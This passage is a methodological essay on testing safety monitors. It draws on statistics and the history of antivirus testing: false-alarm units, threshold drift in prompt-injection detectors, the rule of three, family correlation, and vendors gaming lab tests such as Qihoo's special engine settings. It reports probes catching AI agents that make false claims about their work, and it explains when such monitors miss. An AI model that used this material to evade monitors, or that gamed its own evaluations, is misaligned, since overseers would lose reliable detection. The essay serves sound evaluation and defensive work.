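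Another language model compared each agent's statements with the record of what it had done. Zhang and colleagues then fed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on its activations to look for deception. Each run's score was the score of its most suspicious token. They tested one probe on runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 with false claims and 295 without. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

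| False alarms per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

At a strict threshold, the detection rate depends on how many deceptive runs outscore the few most suspicious-looking harmless turns, and most of these runs didn't. When Zhang and colleagues combined this probe with two others, for concealment and evasive wording, the AUROC was 0.943, but the detection rate at a 2% false-alarm rate was only 35.9%.

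The exact percentages could easily have been different, because there were so few deceptive runs. Choosing a monitor by its AUROC would still be unwise when raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point can triple the number of attacks it catches.

### False alarms per turn and per session

The table counts the catches per run but the false alarms per turn, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. The runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, so the probe had about 16 chances to raise a false alarm in each. If it flags a share *f* of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm is:

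1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

for a session of *n* turns.

| Turns in the session | 0.1% per turn | 1% per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per turn would therefore flag about 39% of harmless 50-turn sessions. To keep the rate per session at 1%, its rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%.

A monitor's false alarms aren't independent from turn to turn. If some feature of a session triggers the monitor, such as a user who tests network security for a living, the monitor will probably flag many turns in that session and few or none in others. In the extreme case, all the false alarms would fall in 1% of sessions. The share of 50-turn sessions with a false alarm lies between 1% and 39%, so the tester has to count flagged sessions directly.

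Axelsson had to make a similar choice about what to count. With a million log records a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per record would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a rate of 0.1% per event meant 100 false alarms a day. Anyone comparing two monitors should check that both false alarm rates use the same unit.

The unit also affects which benign cases are suitable. When a monitor takes the highest score in a transcript, long transcripts score higher because they contain more text. If the attacks run to 100 turns and the benign cases to 10, some of the monitor's apparent success at detecting attacks can come from the difference in length.

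### When an old threshold meets new data

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one collection may give a very different rate on another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this for detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. He took three published classifiers and a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which he prompted to act as a judge. For each he set the threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, froze it, and moved on to other data. The figures below are false alarm rates:

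| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Ordinary emails and tables | Harmless prompts with suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 1% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge | 1% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A company that had chosen ProtectAI-v2 for its 1% false alarm rate would have found it flagging two in five ordinary documents.

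Comparing detectors only by miss rate can hide a large difference in false alarms. When Biswas planted instructions in documents to divert a model from its task, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 104 of 150 attacks, but ProtectAI-v2 raised nearly three times as many false alarms.

The judge's threshold was wrong in the opposite direction. The judge missed 80.5% of the same attacks, although its AUROC on them was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a company prepared to accept 1% could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks. Biswas regards the threshold as the whole problem. That may overrate the judge, because the *AgentDecept* probe had a higher AUROC and still caught few deceptive runs at a strict setting. A new threshold would not have helped ProtectAI-v2, because its AUROC on these documents was 0.42, which means it tended to score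 the harmless ones higher than the attacks.

Biswas set thresholds on one kind of text and applied them to another, but didn't test them over time, so his figures don't show how quickly a threshold becomes less accurate as users change what they do. The original thresholds also depended on very few prompts. One per cent of 399 is about four, so a few unusual prompts could have shifted a threshold considerably.

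A company can notice this kind of drift without labelling any transcripts. When attacks are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of traffic the monitor flags almost equals its false alarm rate. In the example with ten attacks in a million transcripts, the two differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If a monitor set to a 0.1% false alarm rate starts to flag 0.5% of traffic, something has changed, usually the traffic.

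The company could reset the threshold every week so that it would have flagged 0.1% of the previous week's sessions. In a frozen test, the tester would freeze this rule instead of a specific threshold. But if a new kind of misbehaviour became common, its high scores would push the threshold up, and the monitor would miss more of it.

### Choosing the benign cases

The choice of benign cases can change the false alarm rate as much as the choice of monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop users from getting dangerous information out of its Claude models. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the smaller ones probably made some of them because they couldn't tell advanced chemistry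 from dangerous chemistry.

Neither figure predicts how many alarms the company would get, because few users ask exam questions. Estimating that number requires fresh, ordinary traffic. In antivirus testing, according to AMTSO, vendors quickly add popular clean files to a list of programs to leave alone, so an old collection makes their products look better than they are. AMTSO advises testers to use new files that real people are likely to have, under their usual names and in their usual folders, because some products are more likely to flag a familiar program in an odd place. AI developers can likewise tune a monitor on last month's traffic until its false alarms disappear, which is another reason to take the benign transcripts from after the freeze. The transcripts should also keep their system prompts, tool results and full length.

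Ordinary traffic contains few cases that would tempt a monitor into a mistake. The tester should add a separate set of harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as:

- a security worker testing a network with its owner's permission
- an agent deleting a database because the user asked it to
- a student asking how a poison affects the body
- an email that discusses planted instructions without containing any
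- an agent that fails at a task and admits it.

The last kind matters for any monitor that looks for deception. In *AgentDecept*, every task that pressures the agent has a version without the pressure, and an honest report of failure doesn't count as deception. Without honest reports of failure in the test, a monitor could score well by flagging every failed task.

AMTSO tells testers not to write artificial clean programs, for much the same reasons that it opposes writing new malware. AI testers may have to write some of the suspicious-looking benign cases themselves, since privacy rules can keep real ones out of reach. The invented cases should have their own row in the results. Mixing the benign cases with the attacks in random order also helps. AV-Comparatives does this so that vendors can't adjust their products to detect from the surroundings that they are being tested.

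The tester shouldn't merge the ordinary and suspicious-looking cases into one rate. Suppose 0.5% of a company's sessions involve legitimate security work, and a monitor flags 20% of those and 0.1% of everything else:

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 0.2%

If everyone uses the product equally, 0.5% of users get half of the false alarms. Those users will find the product close to useless, even though the overall false alarm rate looks fine.

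Anthropic has since measured its classifiers on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several versions by the share of traffic they refused in their first week of deployment. This meets the requirement for fresh cases. Some refusals are correct, so the refusal rate slightly overstates the false alarm rate. One week of data can't show how the rate changes as users find new uses.

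Anthropic kept adjusting its classifiers during 2026. In July, Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that might cause false alarms. In August, Anthropic updated the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. The Chinese news report *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (IT之家, 2026) says the company's own tests showed 85% fewer cases in which a biology question made the system fall back to a lower level of service.

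That is a large improvement for biologists, but a relative figure is hard to use. Falls from 20% to 3% and from 1% to 0.15% are both 85% reductions, but only the second would suit a company that can tolerate alarms on 1% of its biology questions. Anthropic would also have to give the classifiers' miss rate before and after the update to show that the classifiers had become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, and not just more lenient.

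Fable 5 still restricts requests for professional biology research and drug development. Most people making these requests presumably mean no harm, but the company blocks them on purpose. AMTSO recommends counting policy blocks separately from a detector's mistakes. AI testers should do the same but still publish both numbers, because either kind of block disrupts a chemist's work equally.

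## How many test attacks are needed

Suppose a tester sets a monitor's threshold to meet the agreed false alarm limit and runs the monitor on 300 new attacks, and it catches them all. The measured miss rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A monitor that misses one attack in 1,000 would still catch all 300 about three times in four. The tester therefore needs to know how high the true miss rate could be.

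### When the monitor misses nothing

Call the true miss rate *p*. The monitor catches any one attack with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attacks are independent, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the miss rate at which a clean result would be a fluke with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

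*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a monitor catches all 300 test attacks, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% (3 divided by 300) on its miss rate. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all 300.

Showing that a monitor has a low miss rate takes many attacks. If the monitor misses none, the tester needs 29 attacks to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. A single miss in *n* attacks raises the upper limit on the miss rate from about 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so after one miss in 300 attacks the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

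*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to get harmful answers out of AI models. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could give them to up to 0.57% of such prompts. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score. Antivirus tests have the same limit. AV-Comparatives used 212 test cases in its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) and warns that a product that scores 100% won't always protect against everything. By the rule of three, such a product could miss up to 1.4% of similar malware.

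The usual error bar doesn't show how uncertain a perfect score is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate *s* over *n* cases as √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*), which is zero when *s* is 100%, even if the test had only five cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

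A company can also use an upper limit on the miss rate to choose its threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this with labelled unsafe cases, and says that no existing monitoring tool for language models guaranteed such a limit. The method's guarantee can't be expected to hold for attacks unlike the labelled cases.

### Attacks from the same family

The rule of three assumes that attacks are independent, but attacks from the same family aren't. This is why the 45 variants in the Cylance test were closer to nine independent results. If the 300 attacks come from ten families of 30, the tester learns much less than from 300 independent attacks.

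To see how much less, score each attack 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if it catches it. Let *v* be the variance of one score, and *r* the correlation between two scores from the same family. For *m* independent attacks, the variance of the total would be *mv*. For *m* attacks in one family, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds a further *rv*:

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

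The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. For families of 30 with a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

effective number = 300 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 19

The rule of three then gives 3 ÷ 19, or about 15%, whereas a tester who naively divided by 300 would have reported 1%. The 300 attacks provide little more information than the 18 samples in a 2007 antivirus test, which Harley, in *Insider's Guide to Comparative Anti-Virus Reviews*, dismissed as a snapshot of how scanners did against a small set of presumed malware.

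Adding more variants of the same attacks would hardly help. With ten families and *r* = 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20, however many variants the tester adds. But 300 attacks in 100 families of three would have an effective number of 150, and if the monitor caught them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 2%.

These calculations assume families of equal size. If 210 of the 300 attacks belonged to one family and the other nine families had ten each, the effective number would be only about four. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives grouped malware variants so that the same malware wouldn't be over-represented among the 10,000 samples.

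### Where the correlation comes from

The tester can't work out *r* from a clean result, because the correlation describes whether misses tend to fall in the same families and there are no misses. The tester has to assume a value or take one from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the monitor that missed some of the same attacks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) similarly uses earlier results to plan the precision of language model evaluations.

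Miller's figures give some idea of plausible values. Miller measured how much the standard error grew on three question-answering tests once the calculation allowed for related questions:

| Test | Related questions | Average group size | Growth in standard error | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 16 | 3.05 times | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 10 | 1.88 times | about 0.3 |
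| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3 | 1.10 times | about 0.1 |

Squaring the growth gives the design effect, and solving for *r* then gives the last column. The questions cover reading and mathematics, so the results are only a rough guide to monitors. Repacked copies of one virus may well have a correlation close to 1.

Since the value is uncertain, it makes sense to publish the limit for several values. For a clean result on ten families of 30, the exact formula gives:

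| Assumed *r* | Effective number of attacks | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The last row counts each family as a single attack, which is the safest choice for a tester with no other data.

### Resampling by family

If the monitor misses some attacks, the tester can estimate the uncertainty from the results. Suppose it misses 45 of the 300 attacks, or 15%. It catches everything in seven families, but misses three of the 30 attacks in the eighth, 12 in the ninth and all 30 in the tenth. The usual formula, which assumes the attacks are independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 19% for the miss rate.

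To resample by family, the tester draws ten families at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so a family can come up several times or not at all. The tester then calculates the miss rate over all the attacks in the drawn families, counting a family's attacks once for each time it was drawn. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of these miss rates form the interval. In this example it runs from 0% to about 36%, because the miss rate depends so much on how often the tenth family is drawn.

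The lower end can't be right, since the monitor does miss some attacks. It comes from draws that contain only the seven families with no misses, and it's a sign that ten families are too few for a reliable interval. Resampling is also useless when the monitor misses nothing in the test, because every draw then gives a miss rate of 0%.

Software for this is easy to find. For instance, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole groups. Many evaluators apparently don't resample this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

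### How chance produces a ranking

Small tests are even less reliable for ranking products. Igor Muttik raised this problem in his paper *Comparing the comparatives* at the 2001 Virus Bulletin conference. According to Košinár and colleagues, he argued that when a test covers only a small part of all malware, its margin of error may be too large for the result to mean anything. Nine years later, they complained that many testers still ignored this.

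AV-Comparatives gives the example of two products, one that detects 80% of malware and one that detects 70%. In a test with ten random samples, the better product scores higher only about 60% of the time. The two tie 18% of the time, and the worse product scores higher the other 22%. The lab therefore considers 100 cases the minimum, though even then the worse product would score higher in about one test in 25.

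Close contests need far more. Košinár and colleagues simulated two scanners that detect 97.0% and 96.9% of a million files, and counted how often a random subset failed to put them in the right order:

| Files in the test | Wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 8.2% |

When two products differ by a tenth of a percentage point, a ranking based on 1,000 files is little better than chance. Few buyers would care about a difference that small, but a published ranking still places one product above the other.

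### Comparing two monitors on the same attacks

A tester can get more out of the same attacks by looking at which ones each monitor caught. Suppose two monitors run on 200 attacks, all from different families:

| | Monitor B catches it | Monitor B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A catches it | 146 | 4 |
| Monitor A misses it | 16 | 34 |

Monitor A detects 75% of the 200 attacks and monitor B detects 81%. The monitors agree on 180 attacks, so only the other 20 help show which is better. Monitor B detects 16 of those and monitor A detects the other 4. If the monitors were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that detects any of those 20, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The paired 95% interval for the difference in detection rates runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points. If the tester instead treats the two rates as separate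 results, the interval runs from −2 to +14 points, which leaves open the possibility that monitor A is better.

Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. It helps as long as both tend to find the same questions hard, since the variance of a difference falls as the two scores become more correlated:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

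When attacks come in families, the tester should calculate the difference for each draw of whole families.

AV-Comparatives groups products with similar results. In its March 2026 test of 20 products, the 14 best each missed between two and nine of the 10,000 samples, and the lab put them all in the top group. That seems right, because luck could explain the gap. If the best and worst of the 14 were equally good and no sample got past both, their 11 misses would split at least as unevenly as nine to two about 7% of the time. Comparing the two extremes of 14 products makes a wide gap even more likely. The published totals don't show which samples each product missed, so readers can't make the paired comparison. The next product missed 41, which is hard to explain by luck unless many of the 41 were related.

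In the document that contains its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, AV-Comparatives says it considers all products in one group of its Real-World Protection Test equally effective, provided their false alarm rates are below average. The boundaries between groups deserve less trust, because the lab draws them with hierarchical clustering, which joins products with similar scores but doesn't test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The testers may also overrule the clustering. In its *File Detection Test September 2016* (2016), the lab put products that scored 99.9% and 99.8% in different groups, although it said only that its margin of error was below 0.2%.

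### The chance that the next attack is of a new kind

All these calculations concern attacks like the ones in the test. A company may also want to know how likely the next attack is to be of a kind it has never seen. The Good-Turing estimate answers this from a list of past incidents:

chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 14 kinds occur only once among them, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 14 ÷ 200 = 7%. This works because any of the 200 incidents could have come last, and the last one would have been of a new kind only if no other incident was of its kind, which is true of 14 of them.

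The statistician I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Böhme brought it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing like an ecologist's search for new species. A program called a fuzzer feeds random inputs to the software under test, and each new behaviour they trigger counts as a species. If no error has appeared so far, an input that exposed one would belong to a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

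The 7% is the chance that an attack is of a new kind, not the chance that the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses 70% of attacks of new kinds, those misses would be about 5% of all attacks.

The estimate depends on how finely the company divides its incidents into kinds. If it treated every incident as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%, so the company has to set the categories before counting. The estimate also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. New kinds are probably the easiest to overlook, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

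Two hundred incidents is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee on the estimate's error that holds for any mixture of kinds. With 200 incidents and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 36 percentage points of the truth. The estimate is usually much closer than that, but narrowing the guarantee to five points would take about 10,000 incidents. The standard estimate also assumes that the tester fixes the number of cases in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit that stays valid even if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough.

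A more serious problem is that Good-Turing requires independent draws from a fixed mixture of kinds. A fuzzer that picks inputs at random comes close to this, but attackers choose what to do next. If a company starts blocking the three most common kinds of attack, attackers will look for others, and the share of new kinds may suddenly jump from 7% to 50%. The past 200 incidents can't be used to predict that jump. The AI system's own misbehaviour can change just as suddenly when the company installs a new model. The estimate is therefore best read as the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind if nothing changes. The rule of three has the same limitation, because it only covers attacks drawn from the same source as the test.

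### The average or the worst family

The tester can report the average miss rate over likely attacks or the miss rate for the worst family. The average estimates the share of attacks that will get past the monitor if future attacks resemble the expected mixture. The worst family's miss rate suggests how often attacks would get past the monitor if an attacker found its weak spot and kept using it.

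Averaging results across attacks requires deciding how much each attack counts. For its 2016 test, AV-Comparatives used Microsoft's data on how common each malware family was, and included more samples from the more common ones. Košinár and colleagues use Sasser, a worm that once spread widely across the internet, to show the danger of equal weights. If Sasser were one file among 10,000, missing it would take only 0.01% off a scanner's score. In *Does Prevalence Matter?*, Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues (2015) asked whether vendors should lose more for missing malware with more victims.

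The tester also has to decide whether to average over attacks or over users. In another example from Košinár and colleagues, a product stops six of eight attacks on one user and neither of two attacks on another. It stops 60% of all the attacks, but the average of its rates for the two users is 37.5%.

An average detection rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues ran eight commercial malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Most of the detectors caught about half of the malware, but some caught almost no malware in file types other than ordinary programs. About 1,000 of the malicious files had never been public. Signature-based products caught only about 4% of these, and machine-learning products caught about ten times as many, but the new files were just 2% of the malware, so they had little effect on the average.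 When Bridges and colleagues assigned the same cost to every missed file, a signature-based product came out best, but the machine-learning products did better when missed new files cost much more.

A low average miss rate also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rule of three is based on the same calculation.

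The worst family's score can also mislead, because chance alone will make some family look bad. Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of catching each attack, whatever its family, and is tested on 30 families of five attacks each. There is an 83% chance that it will catch two or fewer of the five in at least one family, so the tester will probably report a detection rate of 40% or less for the worst family. Before publishing that figure, the tester should check it with fresh attacks from the same family. An attacker may also know of a family that the monitor catches less often than any in the test.

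The two figures call for different test sets. The average needs many families, while the worst-family figure needs many attacks in each. Here is what a clean result on 300 attacks would establish, again with a correlation of 0.5:

| Test set | Overall miss rate could be | Miss rate in any one family could be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 families of 3 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 families of 30 | 14% | 10% |

A company that mostly faces a broad range of ordinary misuse should prefer the first test set. A company worried about a single determined attacker would learn more from the second, provided the ten families include the ones that attacker is likely to use.

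## Who runs the tests and how they can be gamed

In antivirus testing, the vendor often pays the lab that tests its product. A vendor may commission a test, as Cylance did, or pay a fee to enter a comparison. It may also buy private tests or advice from a lab that reviews its products in public. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* explains that NSS Labs, an American lab, let vendors into its group tests for free but earned money from paid tests and from selling its reports.

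A lab that depends on vendors for its income has a reason not to upset them. Even honest results can mislead if the vendor chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a product detects 80% of new attacks, and its vendor pays five labs to test it privately on 100 independent attacks each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one lab will measure 85% or more. If the contracts allow it, the vendor can advertise that result and withhold the other four. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the vendor paid for, as well as who paid for the one they are reading about.

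### AMTSO's principles and protocol

Vendors and testers set up AMTSO in May 2008 over concerns that tests weren't keeping up with new malware and detection technology, eWeek reported. The ten principles it adopted that October allow vendors to pay for tests, but testers must treat every product equally. AMTSO encourages testers to disclose significant payments, such as a fee for the test itself or a large share of the lab's income from one vendor. A published test must include details of the product versions, settings and samples. All parties must act in good faith, which rules out cheating, misleading publicity and threats.

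These principles were too general to settle most arguments, so AMTSO's members later voted for a detailed procedure. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a tester must announce a public test between two months and five working days before it starts. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester may include its product anyway. Vendors can also register as participants at no extra cost, which gives them more rights and more duties:

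| | Tester | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Publishes or sends out a plan with the purpose, method, scoring and source of the samples | If registered, discloses conflicts of interest and any difference between the test copy and the users' copy |
| During the test | Treats all products equally and lets registered vendors check their product's settings | Must not change the product in order to influence the result |
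| Afterwards | Discloses the funding, conflicts of interest and other services that vendors could buy | If registered, may publish a comment on AMTSO's website, to which the tester may reply once |

The ban on changing the product is hard to enforce. Vendors may keep sending out ordinary updates during a test, and an update meant to influence the test may look like any other.

A tester doesn't have to let vendors dispute the results, but must state in the test plan whether they can. The tester may charge for disputes or allow them only for paying clients, which can affect the scores. Suppose two products each miss 20 of 200 samples, including five broken files. One vendor pays to dispute its misses and gets the five files removed from its results, so its score rises from 90% to 180 ÷ 195 = 92.3%. The other vendor doesn't pay, and its score stays at 90%. AMTSO requires a clear note beside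 the scores when a tester restricts who can dispute results and only some vendors take part.

AMTSO checks whether a tester followed the procedure and publishes its finding. It doesn't vouch for the accuracy of the results, so a test can comply fully and still use too few attacks or the wrong labels.

### Qihoo's special settings

In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of submitting a product that behaved differently from the one its users had. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the labs' finding that, of the product's four detection engines, every copy submitted for testing had Bitdefender's switched on and Qihoo's own switched off. As far as the labs could tell, copies in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings by default. Users could change the settings, but most people keep the defaults.

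The labs' data suggested that ordinary users got considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, Qihoo was using Bitdefender's engine and had just tied with Bitdefender and Kaspersky for first place in an AV-TEST ranking. The labs revoked all the certifications they had given Qihoo that year.

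Qihoo replied that some add-ons Western labs classify as malware are legitimate in China, and that all Chinese vendors adjust their products for foreign tests. That could justify different rules for those add-ons, but it doesn't justify advertising scores from an engine that most users weren't running. After several requests from the labs, Qihoo confirmed that the engine settings differed. It had also directed the product's look-ups to servers closer to the labs. But it later denied supplying a different version and withdrew from all three labs' tests, as the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports.

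The investigation also found flags with the names of test labs inside products from Qihoo and two other Chinese vendors, Baidu and Tencent. *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* reports that the labs found no evidence that the flags gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted their explanations. AV-TEST then found strong evidence that one vendor's product was skipping certain files, recognised by name, to look faster in speed tests. The vendor was apparently Tencent, which is named in Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results*.

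Testers should therefore test the copy that ordinary users run. Downloading the product from the vendor's website isn't always enough, because the labs found Qihoo's test settings even in copies on pages that seemed public.

An AI company could give the tester a different version of its monitor from the one it uses, perhaps without meaning to cheat. For example, the test version might average ten ratings per transcript, while the version in daily use takes only one to save money. To check for this, the tester can take transcripts that the live monitor has already scored, run them through the test copy and compare the scores. Planting attacks in live traffic avoids the problem, since there is no separate test copy.

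### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

In 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the work, partly because the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, and later ended the arrangement. NSS Labs then obtained a copy of Falcon through another company to include it in a public test. CrowdStrike's licence terms barred customers from giving outsiders access to the software and from doing "any competitive analysis".

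CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before a conference where NSS Labs planned to present the results. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. It held that the public has "a very real interest" in information about products on the market, and that CrowdStrike could publish its own evidence if the results were wrong. The court also thought that a delay would hurt NSS Labs more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, because test results are of little use once the products have been replaced.

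The court described the data as "likely true", but two years later NSS Labs retracted its results for Falcon and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that the lab admitted the test was incomplete and that the lab had not properly enabled Falcon's prevention features. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so it isn't clear what NSS Labs would have conceded without one. Still, CrowdStrike could probably have spotted a wrong setting in minutes if the two companies had cooperated.

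The ruling and the retraction both support letting vendors check their product's settings before a test and reply to the results, but not letting them stop publication. An outside tester of an AI monitor should get these terms in writing before starting, while they can still decline the work.

### Were vendors writing the rules for their examiners?

In September 2018 NSS Labs filed its own antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It claimed that vendors were using their licence terms to prevent independent tests and were boycotting labs that didn't follow AMTSO's protocol. Testers belonged to AMTSO too, but NSS Labs complained that the vendors "easily outvoted" them when AMTSO adopted the protocol.

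AMTSO admitted in court that its vendor members outnumbered its testers. Of the 15 people listed as working on the 2019 version of the protocol, ten came from security vendors and two from testing labs. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) warned that a rule requiring, say, 70% of votes doesn't ensure real agreement if one side holds most of the votes. The statement took no position on whether AMTSO had broken the law, but argued that AMTSO should have to prove its procedures were balanced before claiming a legal exemption for standards bodies.

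AMTSO replied that an NSS Labs employee had helped to develop the protocol, which binds vendors as well as testers. AMTSO's president, Dennis Batchelder, said the organization didn't tolerate secret advantages for vendors who pay more. The court dismissed the claims in August 2019. According to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, the court found that outvoting testers wasn't coercion and that NSS Labs was free to ignore a voluntary standard. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December, saying that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced (NSS Labs, 2019).

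The ruling shows only that NSS Labs had failed to make an antitrust case, so it doesn't establish that AMTSO's rules were balanced. Even a voluntary standard can put pressure on a lab if customers won't work with labs that ignore it. But the protocol lets testers include products against the vendor's wishes and makes registered vendors disclose special test versions. Vendors writing it purely for their own benefit would be unlikely to have included either rule.

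NSS Labs closed in October 2020. It blamed the pandemic, but former employees told TechTarget that its troubles began before then (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020). It has since reopened under new ownership.

### Vendors leave the MITRE evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs yearly evaluations in which it imitates the methods of known hacker groups and records which steps each security product detects. Participation is voluntary for vendors. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) lists 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in 2025.

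All three said that they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that taking part demands a lot of staff time. He admitted that his team might have made the test too hard that year, and that it had let a yearly forum with vendors lapse. Others thought the evaluations had become a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part, called them "vendor theater".

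The three vendors may not have feared a bad result. SentinelOne had detected 108 of 109 steps in 2022, and when Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal, it also advertised 100% detection in the previous two rounds. But a vendor that can already advertise 100% detection has little to gain from a harder test.

The scores were hard to interpret even before the vendors left. MITRE announced in advance which hackers it would imitate and let vendors adjust their products during the evaluation. In 2024, some vendors chose settings that triggered alerts on so much harmless activity that they would have overwhelmed a real security team. MITRE doesn't rank products, so vendors work out their own scores. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all advertised 100%, but they counted detections differently. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100%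 has probably shown only the favourable parts of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the evaluation as a contest.

The average detection rate in MITRE's tests was 75% in 2022 and nearly 100% in 2025. The rise doesn't measure progress, because MITRE imitates different hackers each year, and Techzine points out that weaker products had dropped out. For example, if five hypothetical products detect 95%, 90%, 60%, 45% and 30% of attacks, the average is 64%. If the two weakest leave, it rises to 82%, although no product has improved.

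Testers should publish a list of all the products they meant to test, including those whose vendors refused. They should compare averages between years only for products tested in both.

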